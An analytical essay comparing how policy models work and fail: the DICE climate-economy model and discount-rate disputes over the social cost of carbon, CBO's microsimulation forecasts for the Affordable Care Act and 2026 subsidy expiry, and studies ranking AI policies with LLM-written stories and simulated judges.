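Economists also call climate-economy models integrated assessment models. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes a recent version, DICE-2023.

The model moves forward in five-year steps. World output depends on the number of workers, the stock of capital and a level of productivity that rises over time. The modellers calculate emissions by multiplying output by the carbon dioxide released per dollar, which falls by 1.5% a year at first, and subtracting the share that climate policy prevents. One set of equations then calculates how much of the gas stays in the air, and another converts this into warming. Barrage and Nordhaus set these equations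 so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C, the central estimate of the UN's climate science panel.

The damage function then turns warming into lost output:

share of output lost = 0.003467 × T²

where T is the warming in °C since 1765. At 3°C the world loses 3.1% of its output, and at 4.5°C it loses 7.0%. That leaves people with less to consume and invest, so the loss carries over into later steps.

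The social cost of carbon is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, measured in money. One way to estimate it is to run the model twice, adding an extra tonne in 2020 the second time. The extra tonne makes the simulated world very slightly warmer for centuries, and therefore very slightly poorer. Converting each year's loss of consumption into its value today and adding up the results gives the social cost. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate it from derivatives rather than from two runs, but the idea is the same. Assuming current policies continue, they estimate it at $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

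Officials can use this price to judge a rule. Suppose a vehicle standard would prevent a million tonnes of emissions and cost $100 million. At $66 a tonne, its climate benefit is $66 million, so the standard isn't worth its cost unless other benefits make up the difference. At $176 a tonne, the climate benefit alone exceeds the cost. Both prices come from DICE-2023, and the main difference between them is the discount rate.

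### What goes into the discount rate

Economists convert a future loss into today's value by dividing it by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. Damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $138 today at 2%, $52 at 3% and $1.15 at 7%. The same damage ten years from now is worth $820 at 2% and $508 at 7%, so the discount rate matters much less over that period. Most public projects pay off within a few decades, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does much of its harm later than that.

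Economists usually build the rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, is the pure rate of time preference, which reduces the weight given to people's well-being only because they live later. In the second term, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone who consumes twice as much, a dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

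Only g is purely empirical, though forecasts of growth over a century are very uncertain. δ is an ethical term because it depends on whether a person born in 2100 matters less than one born today. η is also ethical when a government uses it to compare one person's gain with another's. Economists have estimated η from tax systems, savings and insurance, but their estimates range from about zero to well above 2, and what people do with their own money doesn't settle how a government should treat other people's losses.

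Under this formula, a concern for equality can also reduce the weight given to future losses. Someone who cares a lot about the poor will choose a high η, which gives less weight to losses borne by richer people, and at 1.3% growth the average person a century from now consumes 3.6 times as much as today. If climate change left some people poorer than we are, g would be negative for them, and a high η would make their losses count for more. DICE cannot represent this because it treats the world as a single economy with one average level of consumption.

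### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government. It compared damage rising to 5% of world output with a cost of about 1% for cutting emissions, and called for immediate action. Pollitt (2024), in *The Ethics of the Stern Review on The Economics of Climate Change*, gives the review's discount rate as 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. At that rate, $1,000 of damage in a century is worth about $249 today. Nordhaus and some of Stern's other critics preferred a rate close to the 6% that investors could earn. At 6%, the same damage is worth $2.95 today.

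In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) objected that Stern's conclusion "depends decisively on the assumption of a near-zero time discount rate". He thinks modellers should take the rate from how people actually save and invest. In their working paper on DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set δ at 1% and η at 1.5 to match market returns, which gives an average discount rate of 3.9% for the rest of this century. They add that, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what whales eat, matching market returns doesn't endorse the existing distribution of income.

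Another argument for market rates is practical. If investments earn 6%, $2.95 invested today grows to $1,000 in a century. A government that spends $100 now to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would then leave future people worse off than if it had invested the $100 for them.

Stern answered that the money may not be able to replace what is lost. Clean air and stable coastlines will probably be scarcer and more expensive by then, and some damage is irreversible. He also thought market rates were the wrong basis for climate policy, because they come from individuals planning for themselves over at most three or four decades, whereas climate policy is about what a society owes to generations who take no part in today's markets. Even someone who wanted to use a market rate would have to choose one, since long-term government bonds were paying about 1.5% after inflation and shares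 6 or 7%.

Stern's own argument about δ started from equal treatment of people born at different times. With δ at 2%, a person born in 1995 counts for about half as much as one born in 1960, which few people would defend explicitly. Stern allowed a positive δ only because humanity might die out, leaving nobody to benefit. He set it at 0.1% a year, which implies roughly a 10% chance of extinction within a century, and he thought even that looked high.

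Stern's critics examined what the same values implied for saving. In the simplest growth model, with δ near zero and η at 1, society should save almost all its income, which nobody proposes. Stern replied that this model leaves out technical progress, and cited one with 3% annual progress in which the best savings rate was between 19 and 29%. But that example set η at 2, while his review had used 1, so it answered only part of the objection.

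Stern later treated any η from 1 to 2 as reasonable. With growth of 1.5 to 2.5%, this gave discount rates of 1.5 to 5%, a range that includes the 3.9% in DICE. So by then Stern and Nordhaus disagreed less about which discount rates were acceptable than about what the rates should be based on.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's very low discount rate, but argued that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they had supposed. That uncertainty favours a lower rate. If rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, damage of $1,000 in a century is worth either $370 or $1.15 today, for an average of $185. The single rate that gives $185 is 1.7%, far below the 4% midpoint. Barrage and Nordhaus make a similar adjustment for uncertainty about growth in the published version of DICE-2023, where the discount rate starts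 at 4.5% and declines.

They also ran the model with fixed discount rates:

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

Every row uses the same climate equations and damage function. The discount rate also affects which policy has the highest net benefit. At the standard rate, that policy allows 2.6°C of warming by 2100. At a 2% rate, limiting warming to 2°C also passes the cost-benefit test.

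The choice of discount rate matters less for deciding whether to act at all. Even at Nordhaus's standard rate, limiting warming to 2°C leaves the world $107 trillion better off than current policies would, and the best policy leaves it $120 trillion better off. Both figures assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, an assumption Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

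### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has argued since 2013 that the damage function is a worse problem for these models than the discount rate. In his view, modellers choose its shape and size with almost no theory or data to guide them, so the precise prices the models produce give a false impression of knowledge.

Barrage and Nordhaus's own account gives this considerable support. Their 3.1% loss at 3°C combines 1.6 points from a survey of studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points from a "judgmental adjustment" for whatever is missing. The surveyed studies generally leave out extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. The damages are almost twice those of the 2016 version. Barrage and Nordhaus also try another published estimate, a 9% loss at 3°C, which raises the social cost of carbon to $124.

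Some parts of the model are much better tested than others. The carbon-cycle equations closely match the historical record of emissions and concentrations, although they do poorly with very large releases. Nobody can check the damage function at 3°C, because no modern economy has existed in such a climate. At 6°C the function gives a loss of 12.5% of output. With growth of 1.3% a year, that loss would set incomes back only about ten years, which is hard to believe for so much warming. Barrage and Nordhaus warn against relying on the function above 4°C.

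Defenders reply that abandoning the models would not remove the judgements they contain. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage estimates "indispensable for making sensible decisions" about how far to cut emissions. Suppose a government has no price for carbon and considers a standard that costs $80 for each tonne of emissions it prevents. If the climate is the only reason for the standard, adopting it implies that preventing a tonne is worth at least $80, and rejecting it implies that preventing a tonne is worth less. Either way, the government has made a judgement about that value without having to state or defend it.

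Pindyck takes climate damage seriously, and has suggested asking experts how likely a catastrophe is and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid it. Stern, too, considered the social cost of carbon a weak foundation for policy. He preferred to weigh the risks, choose a safe limit for greenhouse gases, and then find the carbon price that would keep the world within it. Both methods still require someone to decide how much safety is worth paying for, but the reasoning may be easier to follow than a formula for losses at temperatures nobody has experienced.

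The defenders' reply therefore justifies having some estimate rather than none, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) put the price at $185 with a newer model, GIVE, and a 2% discount rate, close to the $176 from DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus find that recent estimates generally agree well when they use the same discount rate. But even with the rate fixed at 2%, the range for GIVE runs from $44 to $413, so settling the ethical argument over the discount rate would still leave the price uncertain by a factor of nine.

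### How US officials changed the price

US agencies began using the social cost of carbon after a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel efficiency. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces the official figures since then. All but the 2019 figures are for a tonne emitted in 2030.

| Source | Discount rate | Damage counted | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
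| Obama administration, 2010 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $50 (2007 dollars) |
| First Trump administration, 2019 | 3% and 7% | United States only | $8 and $1 (2016 dollars) |
| Biden administration, 2021 | 2.5% | Worldwide | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| Biden administration, 2023 | 2.5% to 1.5% | Worldwide | $140 to $380 (2020 dollars) |

The Obama administration set up a working group from several agencies to produce a common estimate. In 2017, President Trump disbanded it and told agencies to follow the budget office's 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which used default discount rates of 3% and 7% and focused on domestic effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept similar models and assumptions but changed the discount rate and geographic scope. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% by itself cut the price from $8 to $1 a tonne. The low prices helped justify repealing or weakening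 several earlier rules.

The Biden administration brought back the working group and its estimates, adjusted for inflation. In 2023, the price rose from $89 to $140 at the same 2.5% discount rate because the EPA had updated its methods to reflect newer research. Lowering the rate to 1.5% raised the price further, to $380. The budget office also rewrote its guidance that year to recommend 2% for long-term effects and to count damage worldwide.

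Whether to count foreign damage is partly an ethical question and partly a strategic one. Supporters of a domestic figure say that federal rules should serve Americans, and doubt that other countries will count American losses in return for the United States counting theirs. Supporters of a global figure answer that damage abroad also affects Americans, and that emissions cuts in one country may encourage cuts elsewhere.

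In an invented example, each tonne of carbon does $19 of damage to each of ten identical countries, and each country could prevent one tonne for $50. A country that counts only its own losses will refuse, since it would pay $50 to avoid $19 of damage. If all ten refuse, each suffers $190 of damage from the ten tonnes. If all ten act, each pays $50 and avoids that damage. The domestic figure of $19 is therefore a poor guide to a country's own interest if its decision influences the others, and a better one if it doesn't.

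### US policy in late 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. This time his administration went further than lowering the price. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly requires it, and to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Agencies should not put a dollar value on the harm, even where court rulings oblige them to estimate the quantity of emissions. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, expected few or no cases to call for a dollar value. According to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, the guidance revoked a Biden-era price of $190 a tonne.

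Clark's main argument sounds a lot like Pindyck's. Clark wrote that the uncertainties were too great, and that weighing such figures against firmer costs would "simply mislead the American public". His list of uncertainties includes the discount rate and future economic growth, which economists dispute, but it also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled.

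A cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the price of carbon is not neutral, because the result is the same as if climate damage were worth $0. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its formal finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It estimated that Americans would be up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. The EPA gave climate damage no value in that estimate, arguing that the warming from this one repeal would be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. But almost any single rule would fail that test, and the social cost of carbon exists to price small additions to a large total.

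An analysis in *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), a series from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reaches the opposite result. It estimates that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost $700 billion or more by 2050. The carbon price accounts for only part of the gap between the two totals. The EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of fuel savings from more efficient vehicles, and its repeal covers heavier trucks, which the institute did not model.

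In September, the EPA also repealed most of the greenhouse gas standards for power plants, effective 16 November 2026. The agency expects this to save $160 billion, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. In a later instalment of its series, Resources for the Future estimates that the health benefits lost through the power-plant repeal alone are worth more than twice the EPA's savings. For power plants and light vehicles together, it finds that lost health and climate benefits exceed the savings by more than $3.4 trillion. Any estimate of climate benefits, including the one in that total, depends on a discount rate, but comparing health benefits with savings at power plants doesn't require a carbon price.

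### Why outsiders could argue with the numbers

Stern's critics knew which numbers to change. Outsiders who repeated one of his team's damage calculations in 2006 got an average loss of 4.0% of consumption, compared with 5.0% in the review. When they raised δ from 0.1% to 1%, the loss fell to 1.3%. Anyone can check with a calculator how δ, η and g produce a discount rate. Barrage and Nordhaus publish their equations and data, and the code for GIVE is open. Outsiders did not have this kind of access to CovidSim when Britain locked down.

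Because the assumptions were open, official reviewers could also examine them and propose changes. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended a new modelling framework and a different approach to discounting, and the EPA drew on this advice for its 2023 estimates. But the people able to take part were mostly economists, officials and lawyers. People living abroad had no vote on whether their losses would count, and people not yet born could not object to the value chosen for δ.

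Even with publication, successive administrations changed the discount rate and the treatment of foreign damage by executive order and guidance, without having to persuade their critics. But while there was an official price, a critic could replace 7% with 3% and show the difference. After 2025 there was no official price to correct, so Resources for the Future had to put a price back before it could show what the repeals would cost.

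## The US budget office's forecasts of health-insurance reform

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that estimates for the US Congress what bills would cost, usually forecasts only ten years ahead. People can therefore check its forecasts while they still matter, whereas nobody today can compare a climate damage function with the economy of 2100. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) of 2010, often called Obamacare, was one of the hardest tests of CBO's forecasting. The law extended Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and set up marketplaces where people could buy subsidized private insurance. It also penalized most people who went without insurance, a rule known as the individual mandate.

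### From household records to national totals

CBO's microsimulation starts with a representative sample of individuals and families, and each record includes income, employment, health and current insurance. CBO introduced the current version, HISIM2, in 2019. Hong and Hopkins (2026), both modellers at CBO, describe how it works in *The role of nonfinancial factors*.

The program first applies the eligibility rules to each household. A family might qualify for Medicaid, a subsidised marketplace plan, insurance through an employer, or none of these. The program then calculates what the family would spend on premiums and care under each option, and picks the option with the highest utility, a score for how attractive a choice is. In simplified form:

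utility = value of the household's finances under the option + a constant for that type of insurance + a random term

The constant covers non-financial factors, such as whether people have heard of a plan, whether they want it and how much paperwork it takes. Hong and Hopkins acknowledge that it also compensates for inaccuracies in the model. CBO calibrates the constant to match actual enrolment. For example, if finances alone imply that 900 of 1,000 eligible households would enrol but only 700 do, the modellers lower the constant until 700 simulated households enrol.

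To forecast the effect of a new law, CBO's analysts change the premiums, subsidies or eligibility rules in the model, let the simulated households choose coverage again, and add up how many people have each type of insurance and what the government pays. Unlike EUROMOD, CBO's model lets both households and employers respond to the change. Employers' responses matter because more than half of Americans under 65 get insurance through a job.

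Because CBO sets the constants to make the model match recent enrolment, that match is not evidence that its forecasts are accurate. A new law can also change the constants, an example of the Lucas critique, and CBO then has to adjust them using outside research. Sometimes there is little evidence to use, and for some Medicaid policies CBO builds a separate model. A 2025 law requires many Medicaid recipients to work or do other approved activities. Only Arkansas and Georgia had put such a requirement into effect before. CBO estimated that 2.9 million people would lose coverage in 2034 because they neither met the requirement nor qualified for an exception. It estimated that another 2.8 million would meet the requirement or be exempt but lose coverage because of the extra steps in applying.

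### How the 2010 forecasts turned out

CBO made its ACA projections with an earlier microsimulation. In the table, the figures for insured people come from CBO's review of its record. The marketplace figures for 2014 and 2015 come from the Mercatus Center, a think tank, and the 2016 marketplace outcome comes from *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance*, published by another think tank, American Action Forum.

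| | Projection in 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 with insurance, 2016 | 92% | 90% |
| Marketplace enrolment, 2014 | 8 million | 5.5 million |
| Marketplace enrolment, 2015 | 13 million | 9.5 million |
| Marketplace enrolment, 2016 | 21 million | About 10 million |

CBO came close on the share of people who would have insurance, which had been 83% in 2013, but was much less accurate about where they would get it. *The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that CBO's forecast was 30% too high for marketplace enrolment and about 14% too low for Medicaid enrolment. These errors partly cancelled out in the total, so the total's accuracy is weaker evidence that the model is reliable than it seems.

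CBO's errors in forecasting federal cost, like those for marketplace enrolment, grew over time. CBO reviewed its forecasts of spending on marketplace subsidies and on people the ACA had made newly eligible for Medicaid. Its 2010 estimate was 14% too high for 2014 and 2015 combined, and 43% too high for 2016. Three other forecasters, including the government's Medicare and Medicaid actuaries, did much worse than CBO for the first two years, but for 2016 CBO was no better than their average.

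Even an accurate forecast of spending would not have shown that CBO had estimated the law's effect correctly, because nobody could observe what spending would have been without the law. CBO had forecast that the ACA as a whole would reduce the deficit, but its review could not check this, because nobody can separate the law's effects from everything else that changed Medicare spending and tax revenue. Brookings (2015) reviewed CBO's record on health reforms and found cases where CBO had clearly underestimated a reform's effect. In other cases, spending seemed to have been growing more slowly than CBO thought even before the reform's effects.

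### Court rulings, the economy and the mandate

In 2010, CBO forecast that the uninsured share of people under 65 would fall from over 18% to 7.6% by 2016. It assumed that every state would expand Medicaid, but in 2012 the Supreme Court made the expansion optional, and some states declined. The left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculates that, after adjusting for those states, the uninsured rate fell almost 90% as much as CBO had predicted. It would be unfair to blame the model for the part of the gap caused by states declining, since CBO estimates the effects of a law as written and doesn't try to predict court rulings.

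But the ruling does not explain the large error in cost for 2016, because CBO's May 2013 forecast, made after the ruling, was still 29% too high for that year. CBO attributes its errors mostly to the economy and to how people and employers responded, and less to courts, later laws and administrative decisions. Glied and colleagues estimate that if CBO had known incomes and healthcare prices in 2014, its error in marketplace enrolment would have shrunk from 30% to 18%.

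CBO's clearest mistake about behaviour concerned the mandate. According to CBO's description, a household in 2016 owed either $695 for each uninsured adult plus half that for each uninsured child, or 2.5% of its income above the tax-filing threshold, whichever was larger. An uninsured family of two adults and one child, with income $50,000 above the threshold, owed about $1,738, since 2.5% of $50,000 is only $1,250.

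CBO assumed that people would respond to the mandate more strongly than if the penalty simply added $1,738 to the cost of going without insurance. It expected some people to buy insurance because the law required it, and people to respond more to penalties than to subsidies. In late 2016, it estimated that repealing the mandate would leave 16 million more people uninsured in 2026. A year later, CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* gave an estimate of 13 million in 2027. In 2018, CBO reduced the estimate again, to about 8.5 million, according to HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won’t be as bad for insurance coverage*.

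Hong and Hopkins now write that people responded much less to the mandate than CBO had projected. They judge its effect on the share of eligible people who take up insurance to be very small, which they define as less than one percentage point. The studies they cite find that people reacted more to an immediate premium than to a later penalty that might never be enforced. Since subsidies lower the premium, these findings are nearly the opposite of what CBO had assumed.

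### A new test in 2026

In 2021, Congress temporarily made the marketplace subsidies more generous. Many people on low incomes could get a free plan, and people with incomes above four times the poverty level qualified for subsidies for the first time. The enhanced subsidies expired at the end of 2025. Enrollees then faced an average increase of 114% in their premium payments if they kept the same plan, according to *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF.

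CBO's *The Effects of Not Extending the Expanded Premium Tax Credits* (2024) forecast a year ahead that the expiry would add 2.2 million people to the uninsured in 2026 and 3.7 million in 2027, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. The first figure is lower because CBO expected people to take time to react. To represent this delay in HISIM2, the modellers temporarily raise the constant for marketplace insurance. They also lower it permanently because fewer people can get a free plan, and even a small bill makes more people drop out than its size would explain.

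Early data suggested that CBO had overestimated how much enrollment would fall in 2026. *Who Paid, and Who Stayed?*, an analysis by the actuarial firm Wakely, cites a CBO projection that the whole market for individually bought insurance would shrink from an average of 25.4 million people in 2025 to 20.0 million in 2026, a fall of 21%. But CMS, the federal agency that runs HealthCare.gov, reported in its *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report* that marketplace sign-ups for 2026 fell by only 5%, to 23.1 million.

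But those sign-ups included people whom the marketplaces had re-enrolled automatically and who never paid. KFF reports only 19.2 million people had paid-up coverage in February 2026, 13% below the 2025 high of 22.1 million. Enrolment has probably fallen further since, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Obamacare Continues to Shrink* (2026). KFF thinks average enrolment could fall to 17.5 million by the end of the year. That would be 21% below the 2025 high, the same percentage CBO projected, though CBO's figure also covers plans bought outside the marketplaces.

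The Trump administration disputes that higher prices caused the fall. *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a US health department report by Nelson, Malani and colleagues, estimates that 5.6 million enrolments in 2025 were improper. Some people had misstated their income to get a free plan, and brokers had signed up others without their knowledge to earn commissions. According to the report, the administration's checks removed or blocked 2.9 million of these enrolments and account for the whole fall in enrolment.

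There is good evidence that some of this happened. In 2024, 40% of enrollees in one kind of free plan made no medical claims, while in plans with even a modest premium the share was mostly below 25%. The estimate of 5.6 million is much weaker, because Nelson and colleagues took total enrolment, subtracted the 2019 level and their estimate of people who had moved from other insurance or had been uninsured, and counted everyone remaining as improper. Attributing the entire fall to enforcement also implies that almost nobody left because of the price, which is hard to believe when payments for the same plan had more than doubled.

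The explanations also overlap. If a broker secretly enrolled someone in a free plan, the coverage would end when the subsidy shrank and nobody paid the new bill. That person would count towards the fall in enrolment but might have thought of themselves as uninsured all along. A survey of the uninsured is therefore a better test of CBO's main forecast than enrolment figures. In *ACA Marketplace Enrollment is Down in 2026*, KFF expects such data in January 2027. Some evidence is already available from California, where marketplace enrolment fell by 9%. Covered California, the state's marketplace, reports in *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* that many of those who left now have no insurance.

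CBO's newer projections will be harder to check. In February 2026, it forecast 3.4 million more uninsured people in 2026 than in 2025, and 7.5 million more in 2027, according to The Century Foundation's *CBO Reaffirms Forecast of a Dramatic Reduction in Health Coverage*. Because these figures combine the effects of the end of the enhanced credits, the 2025 law and new marketplace rules, they could turn out right even if CBO has misjudged each of the three.

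### How a score helped pay for a tax cut

Critics complain that lawmakers write bills to get a good score from CBO, so an error in its model can change the law. For example, in November 2017 Republicans were looking for money to pay for tax cuts, and CBO estimated that repealing the mandate would save $338 billion over ten years because fewer people would have subsidised insurance. CNN (2017) reported that the savings could help fund the cuts. The tax law that followed reduced the mandate's penalty to zero.

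The projected savings of $338 billion came from the same analysis as the estimate of 13 million newly uninsured. CBO overestimated how strongly people responded to the mandate, so it overstated both the coverage loss from repeal and the savings. It later cut its estimate of the coverage loss by about a third. If the savings had shrunk in proportion, they would have fallen by more than $110 billion.

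CBO wrote in its 2017 estimate that its revised methods would probably produce smaller effects from repealing the mandate. It kept the old method because the new one was unfinished and Congress was already considering changes to the mandate. It added that, despite the uncertainty, repeal would clearly reduce the deficit by many billions of dollars and leave millions more people uninsured.

CBO had some reason to keep its method. If it had switched halfway through the debate, lawmakers could not have compared new versions of a bill with earlier ones, and the unfinished method might have had errors of its own. But lawmakers who had to pay for a tax cut of a particular size needed to know more than that repeal would save "many billions". CBO could have printed a rough lower estimate beside the official one to show them how much of the savings might not exist.

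CBO's choice of what to count also influences the debate. Its main results are federal costs and the number of insured people. They don't include the medical debt or early deaths that result from going without insurance. CBO leaves Congress to judge how many people's insurance is worth giving up to save a billion dollars.

### What makes the numbers open to challenge

Outsiders can examine a good deal of CBO's work. CBO has published an overview of HISIM2 and parts of its code, and Banthin, Hendel and colleagues, all at CBO, have described its input data. While revising its mandate estimate, CBO consulted its panel of health advisers and experts from outside organisations including the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute. Outsiders still cannot reproduce everything. Hong and Hopkins explain that CBO and other institutions keep their detailed eligibility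 calculations private because the calculations use confidential data or are proprietary. Hong and Hopkins would like researchers to build a public version together.

CBO's record also lets people check specific claims about its reliability. In 2017, Tom Price, Trump's health secretary, dismissed its forecasts for a Republican health bill because, he said, it had been wrong about the ACA. A fact-check published by the television station WBIR compared the old forecasts with the results. Price's side was right that CBO had greatly overestimated marketplace enrolment, but CBO had been close on the uninsured rate, and closer than the Obama administration. This record is a reason to trust CBO's forecasts of total coverage more than its forecasts for any one type of insurance. It doesn't show whether the ACA was a good law, as the Manhattan Institute points out. The subsidies cost less than expected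 partly because fewer people used them, and low use is hardly a success for a law meant to get people insured.

Congress can also ignore the forecasts. CBO (2025) told Democratic lawmakers in June 2025 that letting the enhanced credits expire would leave 4.2 million more people uninsured in 2034, and Congress let them expire. The next January, CBO estimated in *H.R. 1834, as amended by amendment no. 1* (2026) that a bill to restore the credits would help fewer people in 2026 than in the following two years, because enrolment for 2026 would close before shoppers saw the lower prices.

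## Ranking AI policies with simulated judges

CBO could calibrate its model to years of insurance records, but a government choosing rules for AI has little comparable data because most of the rules are new and many of the harms have not happened yet. Researchers at Northwestern University and the University of Amsterdam have tried to work around this by having an LLM write a short story about a harm, then rewrite it as if a law were in force. They measure how much less harmful the events seem in the second version.

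### A law tested on short stories

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, first tried this on Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties such as telling people when AI has generated certain content. An earlier study had used scenarios people had written to compile a list of 50 harms that generative AI might cause through the news. For each harm on that list, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write three stories set in the United States in 2029. They then gave the model the text of Article 50 and had it rewrite each story.

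The researchers dropped 11 of the harms because GPT-4 kept producing stories about something else. These included freedom of expression and discrimination, the latter possibly because a content filter blocked the subject, so the study has no evidence on how the law would affect either. That left 117 pairs of stories, and six raters scored each pair, drawn from a pool of 234 paid raters in the United States.

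The original stories had an average severity of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell by 0.38 in the versions with the law. Raters saw a clear improvement in stories about journalists' jobs and people's well-being, but no reliable change in those about security or social cohesion.

These results depend on what GPT-4 wrote into the plots. In one story, an AI-generated scandal spreads so widely that a candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" tag and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers' corrections. A ministry considering a labelling law would mainly want to know whether real readers would do that. If GPT-4 had described readers scrolling past the tag, the law would probably have scored much worse.

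### Searching for the best set of rules

The same researchers, joined by Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam, extended the method in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026). They searched for the best combination of many possible rules instead of testing one law, and did so separately for three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism in the media.

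The 2024 study provides three stories for each harm. One story about political manipulation follows several people in a small city whose news feeds fill with AI-generated falsehoods. In that story, a labourer reads that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight and considers trying it.

The remedies come from members of the public who read the stories in an earlier study and suggested who should do what. They proposed 31 actions against political manipulation, 16 against unemployment and 26 against sensationalism. They suggested, for example, that news publishers fact-check all stories and that schools strengthen digital literacy. A candidate policy is any selection of actions from one of these lists.

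To score a candidate, the program prompts o3-mini, another OpenAI model, to rewrite the three stories as if the selected actions had become law. It then prompts o3-mini to rate the old and new versions in the role of five judges, including a venture capitalist, a mother who follows the news and a European professor of communication. Each judge rates how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, and how plausible the story is. The researchers revised the model's instructions and chose which judges' ratings to use to bring its scores closer to those of human raters, but they did not retrain it.

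A policy can include or omit each of 31 actions, so there are 2³¹ possible policies, or just over two billion. The researchers couldn't score them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution. For political manipulation, it starts with about 200 random policies and scores each one. It then picks pairs of policies, favouring those with high scores, and usually swaps part of one policy's list of actions with part of the other's. Each action also has a 3% chance of being added or removed. The algorithm keeps the three best policies unchanged and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. This tends to find a good policy, but not necessarily the best one.

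Most runs search fewer than two billion policies. The researchers judged nine of the 31 actions unworkable and excluded them whenever they considered cost, which leaves 2²² policies, or about four million.

### How the weights change the answer

The formula that ranks the policies is

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in harm. For each story, the program adds 0.65 times the fall in severity to 0.35 times the fall in the number of people affected (also rated from 1 to 5), then averages the results for the three stories. If severity falls from 4.2 to 3.2 and the rating for people affected falls from 4.0 to 3.6, the story contributes 0.65 + 0.14 = 0.79.

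C is the total cost, which the program calculates by adding up the cost scores of the policy's actions. Each score ranges from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or a major change in operations).

D is the policy's popularity with the public. Raters gave each action a priority from 1 to 3 and scored their agreement with it from 1 to 7. The program multiplies the two averages for each action, then takes the mean of these products across the policy's actions.

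The weights α, β and γ set how much each of these matters. Before applying them, the program rescales the components by how much they vary among 1,000 random policies, so that it can add ratings, costs and popularity together. The researchers tried several sets of weights, with these results across the three harms:

| Weight on harm, cost, popularity | Average number of actions (range) | Average fall in severity |
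|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 (1–2) | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 (1–2) | 1.42 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 (1–2) | 1.19 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 (2–4) | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 (3–8) | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 (3–13) | 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 (7–15) | 1.76 |

With equal weights, the recommended policy against political manipulation had only one action, which was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. When only harm counted, one recommended policy against sensationalism had 12 actions. The researchers judged four of them unworkable, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. They had let such actions back in to show what happens without expert assessment, and they advise real users to exclude them from the start.

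Like the discount rate in a climate-economy model, these weights are value judgements that data cannot settle. Equal weighting favours short lists partly because of how the formula combines the scores. It adds up costs, so every extra action counts against a policy, but it averages popularity, so adding a popular action can still lower the average. The data-transparency rule has a popularity of 19.74, the highest of the 31 actions, followed by requiring publishers to disclose any use of AI in stories, at 18.90. A policy that combines the two has a popularity of 19.32, lower than the data-transparency rule alone. The best policy would always be the single most popular action if only popularity counted, and doing nothing if only cost counted.

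The researchers averaged popularity so that the formula would not reward choosing everything. That is reasonable, but adding it up would have been just as easy to defend and would have favoured longer lists under the same "equal" weights.

The choice of harms also affects the results. When the researchers combined all three harms into one search with equal weights, it selected about eight of the 62 actions on average. Nearly three-quarters of the selected actions came from the list for political manipulation, and only two came from the list for unemployment. Someone who had lost a job to AI might object that the other two harms had more influence on the selection.

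The results for harm are also suspicious. On average, one action reduces severity almost three-quarters as much as 11 do. Perhaps the first action really would bring most of the benefit, but perhaps the LLM softens a story whenever its prompt includes a new law. A placebo test would help to distinguish these explanations by having the LLM rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas.

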